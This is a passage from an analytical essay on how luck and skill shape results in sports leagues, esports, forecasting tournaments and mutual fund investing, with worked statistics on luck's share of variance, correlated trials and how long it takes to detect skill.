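If we put Eck's baseball pools into the formula and assume that talent follows a bell curve, the expected gap between the best two hitters falls from about 0.20 to 0.19 standard deviations of talent in the population, or by about 6 per cent. The spread across the whole league would fall by a roughly similar percentage. The subtraction for 1911 and 1997 suggested that the spread of skill fell by about two fifths, so a larger pool explains only a small part of the fall, provided that teams found the best people in both years.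 If early scouts missed many of them, better scouting matters more than the larger pool.

The shape of the talent curve is hard to establish. Gary Smith found that 72 per cent of hitters in 2025 were within one standard deviation of the average in wins above replacement, a measure of a player's total value, and 97 per cent were within two. A bell curve would give 68 and 95 per cent. But two players, Aaron Judge and Cal Raleigh, were far ahead of the rest, and Albert also found more very high batting averages than a bell curve predicts. Little can be inferred from the middle of the distribution about the extreme top, where the possible shapes differ. Season results also include luck, which roughly follows a bell curve and can hide the shape of skill.

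The same problem limits Miceli's argument about exclusion. If talent thins out exponentially, the people above a high cut-off are exactly as spread out as those above a lower one. Raising the standard then improves the league without making it more equal. Miceli finds narrowing because he assumes that the skill of the best possible player stays fixed while the minimum rises.

Pool size may still change our view of the leaders. Yan, Burgos and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing baseball players across eras via novel Full House Modeling*, adjust a player's achievement in his season for the number of people the league chose from. Eck applies the method to Ty Cobb, who hit .420 in 1911, and Tony Gwynn, who hit .372 in 1997. Cobb was 3.49 standard deviations above the mean of his fellow regulars, compared with 3.31 for Gwynn. But Gwynn led a pool almost six times as large, and the method puts him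 5.61 standard deviations above the general population, compared with 5.54 for Cobb. The method assumes that the hitter with the season's highest average is the most able in the whole pool. That is a strong assumption, since luck supplied perhaps half of the variance in 1997, and the difference between the two men is very small.

### Basketball and the shortage of tall players

Basketball is the main exception among team sports. Farnam Street quotes Mauboussin's view that luck's contribution has been "rising steadily over time in most sports" but notes that this does not apply to basketball. According to Nelson, Mauboussin says the variance of results in professional basketball has increased as skill has improved.

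The economist Dave Berri blames a small talent pool for uneven competition in basketball. In a blog passage reposted in The Sports Economist's *The Short Supply of Tall People is Getting Longer*, he credits Gould with the idea that leagues become more even as the talent pool grows. Basketball is popular almost everywhere, but few people are tall enough to play it professionally. According to a passage by Mauboussin quoted on the blog Daily Speculations, only about 3 per cent of American men are 6 feet 3 inches or taller, yet almost 30 per cent of players in the National Basketball Association (NBA) are at least 6 feet 10. Classroom Compass explains that once a few teams have the players who are both very tall and very gifted, the other teams must settle for less gifted players.

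Economists measure the imbalance with the Noll-Scully ratio, which divides the standard deviation of teams' win rates by the standard deviation expected if every game were a coin toss. According to Time magazine, the NBA's ratio is persistently above 2.5. Luck's share of the variance is one divided by the square of the ratio, so it is below 16 per cent for an NBA season. Tango and Birnbaum's figures for a baseball season gave about 31 per cent.

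If skill follows a bell curve, a league that employs the best 1 in 100 of its eligible people has a spread of skill about 50% wider than a league that employs the best 1 in 100,000. A small pool could therefore make a substantial difference, but basketball has other sources of imbalance. The Economist's *American basketball is entering a more competitive era* (2023) points out that a team has few players on court, so one star has more influence, and that rich clubs had long been able to afford the penalties for exceeding the salary cap.

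The NBA has since recruited more widely, which provides a rough test of Berri's theory. By 2023 it had more than 100 foreign players, 20 times as many as in 1949. The variance in games won in 2021 and 2023 was the lowest since 1998, and 29 of the 30 teams reached the playoffs at least once in the five years to 2023. Berri's theory predicts this, but the league had also toughened its penalties for overspending in 2011, and The Economist's figures cannot separate the two causes. The magazine also says the change may be temporary.

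### Why "narrow" depends on the scale

Two competitors can be close on one scale and far apart on another. Suppose one completes each step of a task correctly 99 per cent of the time and the other 99.9 per cent. Their success rates on a single step are almost identical, but the first makes ten times as many mistakes. If the task has 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it, the first has a 37 per cent chance of finishing (0.99¹⁰⁰) and the second has a 90 per cent chance (0.999¹⁰⁰).

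The ceiling model has the same ambiguity. The gap between its two players shrank from 20 points to 6.6, but the weaker player stayed exactly twice as far from the ceiling as the stronger one. If the distances are error rates, the players fail on 40 and 20 per cent of steps at the start, and on 13.1 and 6.6 per cent at the end. Their success rates on a single step converge. But on a task that requires ten successful steps, their chances of finishing rise from 0.6 and 11 per cent to 25 and 51 per cent, so the gap between them more than doubles.

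If one competitor's error rate stays twice the other's as both improve, the gap between their chances of finishing a task widens and then narrows. When errors are rare and the better competitor finishes with probability x, the other finishes with probability of roughly x². The difference, x − x², is largest when x is one half, which gives the better competitor a 50 per cent chance of finishing and the other 25 per cent. Further improvement narrows the gap because both approach finishing every time. On a longer task, the gap starts to narrow only at a much lower error rate. For a task of 100 steps, the better competitor must fail on fewer than about 0.7 per cent of them.

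To calculate luck's share, we therefore have to measure skill on the scale that decides the contest. A difference of 0.9 percentage points per step may be small compared with the luck in the total if each correct step earns a point, but it is large if a competitor must get every step right to score at all. The figures for long tasks also assume that mistakes are independent and cannot be corrected. A competitor that notices most of its errors and corrects them in time could finish far more often than we would predict from its error rate per step, and this ability to recover would be part of its skill.

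## Measured luck in sport, and what a longer contest changes

Sports leagues rank competitors by wins and publish every result, so researchers can measure how much luck affects win totals. Their estimates for the same sport can differ a good deal, mostly because the methods count different things as luck and cover different numbers of games.

### Comparing a league with coin tosses

Tango and Birnbaum's coin-toss method works outside baseball too. O'Reilly's *Some Sports Have All the Luck* names Tango as the first to examine which leagues involve the most luck and says that Mauboussin brought the question more attention. In baseball, a team that tossed a coin for each of its 162 games would average 81 wins but might finish with only 69, according to *Which Great Teams Were Just Lucky?* (Society for American Baseball Research, 2005). In a league of 30 such teams, about one a year would do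 that badly.

*The Role of Skill vs Luck in Team Sport Winning* calculates luck's share of the variance in clubs' win rates in English soccer's Premier League. Over three seasons, the standard deviation of those rates was 15.5 percentage points. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of 8.1 points over 38 matches, so luck's share is 8.1²/15.5², or about 27 per cent. Mauboussin had found 31 per cent for 2007 to 2011.

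The table combines results from *Quantifying Skill in Sports with True Score Theory* (2024), which covers tennis, basketball, soccer and baseball, with figures for American team sports from The Conversation's *Why luck plays such a big role in hockey*.

| Competition | Luck's share of the variance in win records | Length of each record |
|---|---|---|
| Men's professional tennis | 5.6% | A whole career |
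| Basketball (NBA) | 12–13% | 82 games |
| Soccer (Premier League) | 27% | 38 games |
| American football (NFL) | About a third | 16 or 17 games |
| Baseball (MLB) | About a third | 162 games |
| Ice hockey (NHL) | 53% | 82 games |

The tennis figure comes from the lifetime win rates of 582 players, so it is a poor guide to a single season and a worse one to a single match. Season length also affects the other rows. Lopez, Matthews and Baumer (2017), in *How often does the best team win?*, note that the best NFL team of the year wins roughly 87 per cent of its games and the best MLB team 61 per cent, partly because the NFL's short season leaves more room for extreme records. They add that the NFL gives teams that finished high in their division harder opponents the next year, which hides some of the difference in skill.

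Their alternative starts from betting odds. When the Chicago Cubs played the Arizona Diamondbacks, the odds implied chances of 55.9 and 46.1 per cent. These add up to 102 per cent because the bookmaker takes a margin, so dividing both by 1.02 gives 54.8 and 45.2 per cent. Lopez and colleagues collected such odds for more than 99 per cent of games in four leagues over about a decade and confirmed that home teams won about as often as the odds implied. They then estimated each team's strength from the odds. Basketball had the widest spread of talent. A typical hockey or baseball game was much closer to a coin toss than a typical basketball or American football game.

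### The φ coefficient

Aoki and colleagues refined the coin-toss comparison for leagues with draws and home advantage. Their coefficient is:

φ = (s² − σ²) / s²

Here s² is the observed variance of the teams' final points, and σ² is the variance those points would have if all teams were equally skilled. In a balanced league, 1 − φ is therefore the share of the observed variance due to luck.

Brazil's top soccer division is an example of how to find σ². Home teams win about half of the matches, away teams win about a quarter, and the rest are draws. A win earns three points and a draw one. If all teams were equally skilled, each would average 1.75 points per home match, with a variance of about 1.69, and 1 point per away match, with a variance of 1.5. Over 19 home and 19 away matches, the total variance is about 61, so the teams' final points totals would still have a standard deviation of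 nearly 8. The league's φ is about 0.63, so luck's share is about 37 per cent.

Even with equal teams, φ would rarely be exactly zero. Aoki and colleagues therefore simulated each season many times with equal teams and found the range that contained 95 per cent of the simulated values. If the real φ fell inside that range, they classed the season as random. They applied the test to 1,503 seasons in 198 leagues from 84 countries. In every league, each team played every other at least twice a season.

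Skill had a clear effect in every basketball season, 99 per cent of volleyball seasons, about 93 per cent of soccer seasons and 82 per cent of handball seasons. The Premier League's φ was around 0.77, which implies 23 per cent luck, fairly close to the coin-toss estimates. Aoki and colleagues report a φ above 0.95 for the NBA, or less than 5 per cent luck, which is harder to accept. It would require teams' win totals to have a standard deviation of about 20 games, whereas the usual estimate of 12 to 13 per cent luck implies about 13. Home advantage changes the calculation far too little to explain the gap.

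They attribute the ranking of sports to scoring. A soccer match averages 2.62 goals, so one lucky goal can decide it, whereas a basketball team scores dozens of baskets. The Conversation gives the same reason for hockey's high share of luck. The argument is sensible, but handball fits it badly because teams commonly score more than twenty goals each. Handball leagues may have more evenly matched teams, which also lowers φ.

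Aoki and colleagues also removed the team furthest from the average, recalculated φ and repeated this until the rest of the league looked random. On average they had to remove half of the teams in basketball, 40 per cent in volleyball, 19 per cent in soccer and 14 per cent in handball. In Spain's top soccer division, removing about three of the 20 teams was enough. Real Madrid was among those removed in all ten seasons and Barcelona in nine. The procedure exaggerates how equal the remaining teams are, because it removes lucky and unlucky teams along with good and bad ones and leaves fewer matches in which to detect a difference. Even so, two clubs clearly accounted for much of the spread of skill in Spanish soccer.

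The method fails for Algeria's top soccer division in 2014–15, where φ was −1.93 and luck's share would be an impossible 293 per cent. The teams finished much closer together than they would have if coin tosses had decided the matches, so the results were very unlikely to be independent. Aoki and colleagues mention collusion or a balancing mechanism as general explanations for negative values. They also report that the season stopped for a time after a projectile from the crowd killed a player, but they do not claim to know what caused the negative φ.

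### Separating pure chance from close opponents

A weaker team can win because the game hands some results out at random, or because it was hardly weaker in the first place. The coin-toss comparison and φ both add these together. Jerdee and Newman (2023), in *Luck, skill, and depth of competition in games and social hierarchies*, give each its own parameter:

chance of winning = α/2 + (1 − α) / (1 + e^(−βs))

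A player's lead in skill, s, is measured in units of the gap between a typical pair of competitors. The luck parameter, α, is the fraction of matches that a coin toss would settle regardless of skill, so even a hopeless player wins α/2 of the time. In roulette α is 1, and in chess it should be close to 0.

The depth parameter, β, is the number of skill levels between typical opponents. One level is the skill gap at which the better player wins 73 per cent of matches when α is 0. William Robertie, a backgammon champion, proposed a similar unit in 1980, but he counted levels between the best and worst players. Jerdee and Newman prefer to compare typical opponents because the gap between best and worst grows as more people take part.

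They fitted the model to records of wins and losses. The last two columns below, calculated from their estimates, show how often the weaker of two players 1 unit apart would win, and how much of that comes from the coin toss.

| Competition | Depth (β) | Luck (α) | Weaker player wins | Part due to the coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrabble tournaments | 0.68 | 0.09 | 35% | 4.5 points |
| NBA basketball | 1.01 | 0.13 | 30% | 6.5 points |
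| Online chess | 1.17 | 0.07 | 26% | 3.5 points |
| Men's professional tennis | 1.44 | 0.04 | 20% | 2 points |
| Men's international soccer | 1.73 | 0.04 | 16% | 2 points |
| *Super Smash Bros. Melee*, a video game | 1.77 | 0.07 | 17% | 3.5 points |

In each of these competitions, most upsets happen because the opponents are close in skill. The coin toss may contribute nothing, since the data for sports and games are generally compatible with an α of 0. When Jerdee and Newman hid a fifth of the matches and predicted them from the rest, the model without α did about as well as the full model for many of the sports and games.

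This suggests but does not prove that α is small. If nearly all matches are close, the data contain few of the lopsided matches needed to measure α, and frequent upsets could result from either a high α or a low β. Jerdee and Newman also left out draws, which were 10 to 30 per cent of matches in the chess and soccer data.

In their data on animals, captive mice have a very clear order of dominance, with a β of 26, but their α is 0.25, so the lower-ranked mouse still wins about one encounter in eight. Fixing α at 0 makes β account for both causes, which lowers its estimate to 2.1 and makes the mice look almost as evenly matched as soccer teams. Among hyenas, which have an α of 0.02 and a β of about 100, upsets hardly ever happen.

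Like the share of luck, depth depends on who competes. International soccer looks deeper than the NBA partly because it includes every national team from the strongest to the weakest, while the NBA admits only elite players. Jerdee and Newman make the same point about world-class chess tournaments, which have few levels of skill even though chess as a whole has many. If an invitational event selected players from the online chess group so that their spread of skill was only a quarter as wide as the group's, depth would fall from 1.17 to about 0.29. The stronger of a typical pair would then win about 57 per cent of decisive games instead of 74, even though the rules of chess would be no more random.

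"Luck-dominated" can therefore describe two different kinds of contest. If α is 0.5, even a perfect player can win at most 75 per cent of matches, so becoming much better brings little gain. In a closed elite event with an α of 0, luck may also account for most of the variance, but a competitor who pulled five levels ahead would win more than 99 per cent of the time. The paradox of skill concerns the elite event, because narrowing the spread of skill lowers β but does not change α.

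### Why repetition favours the better competitor

Luck also loses influence when the same competitors meet repeatedly. Over n independent trials, the variance of the total luck is nσL². The average divides that total by n, which divides its variance by n², so the variance of average luck is σL²/n. Skill is the same in every trial, and its variance stays at σS². The share of luck becomes:

share of luck after n trials = σL² / (nσS² + σL²)

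In this formula, the number of trials and the spread of skill appear only in the product nσS². If the spread halves, σS² falls to a quarter of its value, so it takes four times as many trials to restore luck's original share. In the table, the luck in a single trial is fixed at σL = 5.

| Trials | Spread of skill 5 | Spread of skill 2.5 | Spread of skill 1.25 | Equal skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
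| 1 | 50% | 80% | 94% | 100% |
| 4 | 20% | 50% | 80% | 100% |
| 16 | 6% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
| 64 | 2% | 6% | 20% | 100% |

When all competitors are equally skilled, luck alone determines who wins and by how much, however long the contest. Adding trials shrinks the winner's average margin per trial.

The number of games needed to separate two rivals rises quickly as they get closer in skill. A team that wins 55 per cent of its games against an opponent needs a series of about 163 games, roughly a full baseball season, to come out ahead 90 per cent of the time. A team that wins 52.5 per cent needs about 655. As *Beyond Chance?* points out, whether skill outweighs chance in poker also depends on the number of hands played.

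Repetition also averages out the coin tosses in Jerdee and Newman's model, but it takes more trials. If a coin toss settles a share α of matches, the better player's lead over an even chance shrinks to 1 − α times its size, so the required number of trials grows by a factor of 1/(1 − α)². When α is one half, it takes four times as many trials.

Season length also affects how sports rank by luck. The coin-toss figures imply that the spread of teams' true chances of winning a game is about 5.2 percentage points in hockey and 5.4 in baseball. If baseball teams played 82 games instead of 162, luck's share would rise from 34 to about 51 per cent, almost as high as hockey's 53. Hockey therefore tops the list more because of its shorter season than because of the scarce goals, deflected shots and heavily padded goalkeepers cited in The Conversation. Those features may well make a hockey game hard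 to predict, but a baseball game is about equally hard, as Lopez and colleagues also found.

*Randomness in Competitions* (2012) estimates how often the strongest team finishes with the best record. In baseball, which has the longest season in American sport, the weaker team wins 44 per cent of games, and the strongest team's chance of finishing first is only 31 per cent, even over 162 games. In American football the weaker team wins less often, in 37 per cent of games, but the season is only 16 games long, and the strongest team's chance is 30 per cent. In hockey it is 32 per cent. The chance is higher in the NBA, at 45 per cent, because upsets are rare and the season is fairly long.

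*What a Shorter Contest Really Costs* (Parshakov, 2026) summarises a 2025 study by Holzmeister and Johannesson of 7,240 matches in seven European soccer leagues. They attributed about 60 per cent of the variation in performance relative to expectation to luck. For a 38-match season, they estimated a probability of 0.34 that the champion's identity is sensitive to chance, and 0.76 that the relegation places are. The 60 per cent figure isn't comparable with the lower shares from φ, because a measure relative to expectation presumably leaves out foreseeable differences in strength.

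### When one result affects the next

The 1/n rule assumes that each trial brings fresh luck. If a player is ill on the day of a match, the illness affects every point, and playing more points that day will not average it out. Suppose that the luck in any two trials has a correlation of ρ. The variance of average luck is then σL²/n multiplied by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, because each trial shares some of its luck with the n − 1 others. The effective number of trials is the number of independent trials that would average out luck equally well:

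effective number of trials = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With a ρ of 0.074, 15 trials are worth about 7.4 independent ones, 30 are worth 9.5 and 60 are worth 11.2. The effective number never exceeds 1/ρ, which is 13.5 here, however many trials are added. This limit can make the four-times rule impossible to satisfy in a single contest. If the spread of skill halved after a contest of 15 such trials, restoring the old share of luck would take about 29 effective trials, so the competitors would have to meet on several separate occasions. Copies of one AI system that all make the same mistake are an extreme case, with a correlation close to 1.

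### A shorter game of Counter-Strike

Most research on shorter formats relies on simulation. In tennis simulations that Parshakov cites, the weaker player wins 10 per cent of best-of-five matches, 13 per cent of best-of-three matches and 20 per cent under a still shorter format called Fast4. These simulations assume the chances of winning each point. Parshakov studied a real change of format in Counter-Strike, a team shooting game with a large professional circuit.

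In Counter-Strike, two teams of five play short rounds on a map and swap sides at half time. In September 2023 the game's publisher, Valve, cut the regulation length of a map from 30 rounds to 24, arguing that fewer rounds would be enough because one-sided rounds had become rarer. A leading player, ropz, predicted "even more random results". The winners of one round can afford better weapons in the next, so rounds are not independent.

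Parshakov collected 72,576 maps from 2022 to 2025. A team that is far ahead can end a map early, so he used only the first half, which always lasted 15 rounds under the old rules and 12 under the new. He rated the teams from their earlier results and measured how much the favourite's winning margin grew with each 100 points of rating advantage. He then divided this growth by the scatter of the margins to get what he calls discrimination, which measures how sharply results separate better teams from worse ones. Discrimination should rise with the square root of the effective number of trials, because the better team's expected lead grows in proportion to the rounds played and the scatter grows more slowly.

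To estimate ρ, he compared teams with similar rating gaps. If rounds were independent, the favourite's score over 15 rounds would have a standard deviation of 1.93 rounds, but the actual figure was 2.77. The variance was about twice what independent rounds would produce, which implies a ρ of about 0.074. On this estimate, the old half was equivalent to 7.35 independent rounds and the new half to 6.60. Removing a fifth of the rounds would lower discrimination by 5.2 per cent, compared with 10.6 per cent if rounds were independent.

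| Comparison | Discrimination after the change, as a fraction of its earlier level |
|---|---|
| Predicted, independent rounds | 0.894 |
| Predicted, correlated rounds | 0.948 |
| Observed, 2022–2025 | 0.901 (95% interval 0.82–0.99) |
| Observed, June 2023 to March 2024 | 0.648 (95% interval 0.52–0.81) |

The shorter half alone could explain the fall over the whole period. The fall in the ten months around the change is far too large for that, and Parshakov does not attribute it to the round count. The new format arrived with a new game engine, which altered movement, weapons and the economy. Starting on the defending side was worth about one extra round per half in the old version and nothing in the new one. Only three weeks in the ten-month window contained matches in both formats, too few to show what caused the fall.

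The practical effect was also modest. By the model's estimate, a favourite with a larger rating advantage than nine tenths of those in the window would win 66.8 per cent of halves before the change and 61.0 per cent after it, counting a draw as half a win. The shorter half alone would have reduced that share only to 65.9 per cent. Across whole maps, the lower-ranked team won 41.7 per cent of the time before the change and 40.8 per cent afterwards, so by the simplest measure, upsets did not become more common. World rankings are a cruder guide than Parshakov's ratings, but that figure gives little support to ropz's prediction.

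The method can overestimate ρ because it counts some lasting skill as correlation between rounds. For example, if a team is better on a particular map than its overall rating suggests, or has just signed a better player, its scores scatter more widely around the prediction, and the method treats that extra scatter as correlation. The benchmark does not depend heavily on ρ, since any value from 0 to 0.2 gives a predicted ratio between 0.894 and 0.975.

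### Who is the best forecaster?

Prediction tournaments have the same problem, with questions in place of rounds. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, works out how many questions it takes to tell a good forecaster from a lucky one. He uses the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is minus the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 or 0), so a perfect score is 0.

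If an event has a true probability of 50 per cent, a forecaster who says 0.5 scores −0.25 whatever happens. A rival who says 0.6 scores −0.16 if the event happens and −0.36 if it does not, an average of −0.26. The rival scores 0.01 lower than the first forecaster per question on average, but luck gives the rival's score on a single question a standard deviation of 0.1, ten times as large as that gap.

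After 100 similar questions, the standard deviation of the average falls to 0.01, the same size as the gap in skill, and the worse forecaster still has a 16 per cent chance of being ahead. After 400 questions, the chance is about 2 per cent. The four-times rule applies here too, so if the rival's error were 5 percentage points instead of 10, it would take 400 questions to reduce the chance to 16 per cent.

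Nobody knows the true probabilities in practice, so MacKay also compares two forecasters directly. If their forecasts typically differ by 0.1, the gap between their average scores over 100 questions has a standard deviation of at most 0.01. A lead of more than 0.02 is then good evidence that the leader is better.

MacKay is a mathematician at the University of York, and few leads in his department's forecasting tournaments were that large. He won the first one, on the 64 matches of the 2010 soccer World Cup, by 0.002. The runner-up had submitted probabilities taken from bookmakers' odds. In the two tournaments that used the Brier score, less than 0.01 separated first place from third, and MacKay concludes that both winners were probably lucky. He thinks the top 15 to 20 entrants could be ranked only to within about three to five places either way.

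His calculation treats the questions as independent, which is a generous assumption for a World Cup. When a team turns out much stronger than expected, everyone who underrated it loses points in match after match, so 64 matches may provide rather less information than 64 independent questions would.

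## Investing: when improvement by everyone removes the advantage of each

Before costs, one investor can beat the market only if another does worse than the market. In a forecasting tournament, by contrast, one entrant's good forecasts don't lower the others' scores. Suppose all the shares in a market together return 8 per cent in a year. Index funds, which hold every share in proportion to its market value, earn 8 per cent. Active investors, who choose their own shares, own the rest of the market, so they must also average 8 per cent. If half of their money earns 10 per cent, the other half must earn 6 per cent.

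Active investors as a group earn the market's return before costs, and less than that after fees and trading costs. *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns* (Fama and French, 2010) calls this equilibrium accounting. It holds at any level of ability, so if every active investor does better research, their average return before costs still equals the market's.

Cochrane and Moskowitz point out in *Luck versus Skill* that investing is unusual because its professionals do not beat an index on average, whereas professional golfers beat amateurs and a good tax lawyer is worth hiring. They attribute this to competition that is more ruthless and easier to enter than in other fields. They are more puzzled that anyone takes the losing side of a trade, since an investor can avoid it by holding the index and refusing every trade that would move their holdings away from its proportions.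 If everyone did this, well-informed traders would push prices to the right level without finding anyone to profit from.

Mutual funds, which pool the money of many savers, are only some of the active investors, so as a group they could win at the expense of the rest. Fama and French tested this with American share funds from 1984 to 2006. They measured each fund's excess return, or alpha, which is the return above what its exposure to the market and other known risks, such as holding small companies or cheap "value" shares, would give. Before expenses, the average dollar in these funds had an excess return of 0.13 or −0.05 per cent a year, depending on the benchmark. After expenses, its excess return was between −0.8 and −1.0 per cent a year.

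### Why fund returns moved closer together

Equilibrium accounting fixes the average of funds' results but not their spread, so the paradox of skill could still apply to funds. As evidence that it does, Mauboussin points to a long fall in this spread. Swedroe's *Why Alpha's Getting More Elusive* shows the chart, which plots the standard deviation of excess returns for American large-company funds over about five decades, averaged over rolling five-year periods. Swedroe takes the fall as a sign of tougher competition, as with the disappearance of .400 hitters.

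But a fund's excess return reflects both skill and luck, and the chart cannot show which shrank. Investing has no equivalent of baseball's coin-toss calculation to separate them, and the dispersion of returns can fall for at least two reasons unrelated to ability.

Funds may narrow the spread of excess returns by copying their benchmark index more closely. Active share is the part of a fund's portfolio that differs from the index. According to *The Success Equation*, as quoted by the research firm Valuentum, average active share fell from 75 per cent in 1980 to about 60 per cent in 2010. Suppose a manager's own choices beat the index by 4 percentage points. The fund beats the index by 3 points if its active share is 75 per cent, but by only 2.4 if it is 60 per cent. Losses from bad choices shrink in the same proportion. If every fund makes this change, the spread of excess returns falls by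 a fifth, although no manager has become better or worse. The effects of skill and luck both shrink by a fifth, so luck's share of the results stays the same.

The other reason is that shares themselves may perform more alike. If every share returned 8 per cent, the best stock picker would do no better than the worst. De Silva, Sapra and Thorley (2001), in *Return Dispersion and Active Management*, found that the standard deviation of returns across actively managed American funds rose from 5 per cent in 1996 to 24 per cent in 1999. They concluded that the increase came mostly from a wider spread in the returns on individual shares and had little to do with the range of managers' talent, which could hardly have widened so much in three years.

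Mauboussin and Callahan (2020), in *Dispersion and Alpha Conversion*, confirmed the link over a longer period. For each year, they split roughly the thousand largest American companies into a better and a worse half by return. In 2019 the better half returned an average of 52.2 per cent and the worse half 8.5, a gap of 43.7 points. From 1985 to 2019, this gap had a correlation of 0.78 with the standard deviation of funds' alpha, so it statistically accounts for about 61 per cent of the year-to-year variance in that spread. They call skill without opportunity the paradox of skill. But when all shares move together, funds' returns differ little even if their managers differ greatly in skill.

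Skill may have converged as well. Mauboussin told a conference that investors had withdrawn $1.8 trillion from active management since the 2008 financial crisis (Institutional Investor, *The Paradox of Skill Adds to Active Management Woes*). If the least able investors leave first, those who remain are closer in skill, as happened in baseball when teams stopped hiring weak players. The falling dispersion is consistent with this, but dispersion would also fall if funds had only moved closer to their indexes.

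### Funds compared with a world without skill

Fama and French estimated the spread of skill more directly. Some of the 3,156 funds in their sample were bound to have excellent records by luck. To estimate how many, they subtracted each fund's estimated alpha from its monthly returns, so that the fund kept its ups and downs but had a true excess return of zero. They then built 10,000 artificial histories, each made by drawing 273 months at random, with repeats allowed, from the 273 months of the period. Within each history, every fund received the same months, so funds that tended to rise and fall together still did.

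For each fund, real or simulated, the estimated alpha is divided by its standard error, the typical size of the luck in the estimate. The table shows this ratio at several points in the ranking of funds.

| Position among funds | Simulation, true alpha of zero | Real funds before expenses | Real funds after expenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | −1.71 | −2.19 | −2.84 |
| 50th percentile | −0.01 | −0.06 | −0.62 |
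| 90th percentile | 1.30 | 1.59 | 1.01 |
| 95th percentile | 1.68 | 2.04 | 1.54 |
| 99th percentile | 2.45 | 3.03 | 2.47 |

Before expenses, the best real funds did better than luck alone would explain and the worst did worse, so managers differ in skill. After expenses, only the very best funds match the simulation, in which every manager has just enough skill to cover costs. Funds around the 90th percentile beat the benchmark by more than 3.3 per cent a year while in the sample, but in about nine out of ten simulations the fund at that percentile had a higher ratio. Fama and French infer that most of these managers were not skilled enough to cover their costs.

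They then added skill to the simulation. They gave each fund a true alpha drawn at random from a bell curve centred on zero, and widened the curve until the simulated records resembled the real ones. A standard deviation of about 1.25 per cent a year before expenses fitted best, with a plausible range of 0.75 to 1.75. On this estimate, about 16 per cent of managers have a true alpha above 1.25 per cent and only 2.3 per cent have one above 2.5 per cent. Among funds with more than $1 billion, a smaller standard deviation of about 0.75 per cent fitted the better performers.

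We can use these figures to estimate luck's share of the variance in funds' whole records. The average standard error of a fund's alpha was 3.4 per cent a year, for records that averaged 112 months, so luck's share is roughly 3.4²/(3.4² + 1.25²), or 88 per cent. Of two randomly chosen funds, the one with the better record has the more skilled manager about 61 per cent of the time. Swedroe, in *Sorting Luck From Skill*, cites research that attributes about 92 per cent of the differences in fund performance to luck.

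An earlier study by Kosowski and colleagues found much more skill than Fama and French did, but it simulated each fund separately. Fama and French objected that this ignores the way funds move together. Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, argue that both studies are wrong. They find that the method of Kosowski and colleagues too often detects skill, even when no fund has any, while Fama and French's can miss funds with large true alphas.

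Fama and French's method can undersample funds that existed for only a few years. Such a fund may receive very few of its own months in a simulated history, and a short record produces more extreme ratios. Fama and French had expected cases in which a fund received too many months to offset this. If they do not, the simulated world contains too many extreme records, and truly good funds stand out less than they should. The estimate of 1.25 per cent comes from the same kind of simulation, so it may be too low.

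### Sixty-four years to show skill

Consider a manager one standard deviation above average, with a true alpha of 1.25 per cent a year before expenses. Suppose that luck moves the fund's yearly result by 5 per cent in a typical year. By the 1/n rule for repeated contests, luck in the average of T years has a standard deviation of 5/√T. A common threshold for evidence of skill is an average at least two of these standard errors above zero:

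1.25 = 2 × 5/√T, so T = (2 × 5/1.25)² = 64 years

Even then, the manager has only an even chance of passing, because luck is as likely to put the measured average below 1.25 per cent as above it. An 84 per cent chance requires an expected lead of three standard errors, which takes 144 years. About one unskilled manager in 44 would also pass by luck, or about 72 in a group the size of Fama and French's sample.

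The 5 per cent for yearly noise is an assumption. Judging by published figures, the noise could be somewhat lower or much higher. If luck's share of yearly results is 92 per cent and the spread of skill is 1.25 per cent, the yearly noise is about 4.2 per cent. Fama and French's average standard error, scaled from 112 months to one year, gives about 10 per cent. That is probably too high, because funds with short records raise the average standard error.

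| Yearly noise | Years needed with a true alpha of 1.25% | Years needed with a true alpha of 2.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2% | 45 | 11 |
| 5% | 64 | 16 |
| 10% | 256 | 64 |

Kowara and Kaplan (2018), two Morningstar researchers, likewise conclude that judging a manager by performance takes decades, far longer than the usual evaluation periods of three, five or even ten years. Few managers run the same fund for that long, and the calculation assumes that a manager's skill never changes.

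More independent decisions shorten the wait. Mauboussin and Callahan use a rule by Richard Grinold, formerly head of research at Barclays Global Investors:

information ratio = information coefficient × √breadth

The information ratio is a fund's excess return divided by the yearly noise in it, so our manager's is 1.25/5, or 0.25. The information coefficient is the correlation between the manager's forecasts and the outcomes, and breadth is the number of independent opportunities in the period. A manager who makes four times as many equally good and independent decisions doubles the ratio and needs a quarter of the time to pass the two-standard-error test. Mauboussin and Callahan consider a long-term ratio of 0.10 good and one of 0.50 excellent. Passing the test takes 400 years with a ratio of 0.10 and 16 years with a ratio of 0.50.

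High-frequency traders can prove themselves much sooner. Elwyn Berlekamp, an early contributor to the hedge fund company Renaissance Technologies, said that a firm that trades a lot needs to be right only 51 per cent of the time. If each trade wins or loses the same amount and the trades are independent, a 51 per cent success rate is two standard errors above chance after about 10,000 trades. A busy trading firm could make that many in days, while a manager who buys 20 stocks a year would need 500 years.

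### Better managers without better returns

Pástor, Stambaugh and Taylor (2015), in *Scale and Skill in Active Management*, found that the active fund industry became more skilled over time without performing better. Swedroe reports that their measure of average skill rose from −5 basis points a month (about −0.6 per cent a year) in 1979 to +13 (about +1.6 per cent a year) in 2011.

Chicago Booth's *Why Active Managers Have Trouble Keeping Up with the Pack* reports that the number of active funds grew from 145 to 1,574 over the same period. When more funds search for the same underpriced shares, they bid the prices up sooner and leave less profit for each. Skill here therefore means what a fund could earn if the industry had not grown. Nobody can observe that directly, and overestimating how much growth reduced returns would exaggerate the rise in skill.

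Comparing funds in the same month avoids much of this problem, because they all face an industry of the same size. Pástor and colleagues found that funds up to three years old outperformed those more than ten years old by 0.9 per cent a year, as Swedroe reports. The improvement came from new funds better than the existing ones, possibly because their managers were better educated or knew newer technology. Older funds faced better rivals each year but did not become worse at choosing shares themselves.

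Swedroe presents these findings as the paradox of skill, but they concern the average level of skill, and the paradox requires a narrower spread of skill. Pástor and colleagues describe how competition removed the returns that greater skill would otherwise have earned. This can happen while managers differ in skill as much as ever. The 0.9 per cent gap between young and old funds is large compared with the spread of 1.25 per cent among all managers.

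The same distinction applies to Sebastian and Attaluri's *Conviction in Equity Investing* (2014). *Alpha and the Paradox of Skill* reports that they estimated the share of skilled managers fell from about 20 per cent in 1993 to 1.6 per cent in 2011. They classified managers by excess return after costs, so a manager could drop out of the skilled group simply because rivals improved.

### When money follows skill

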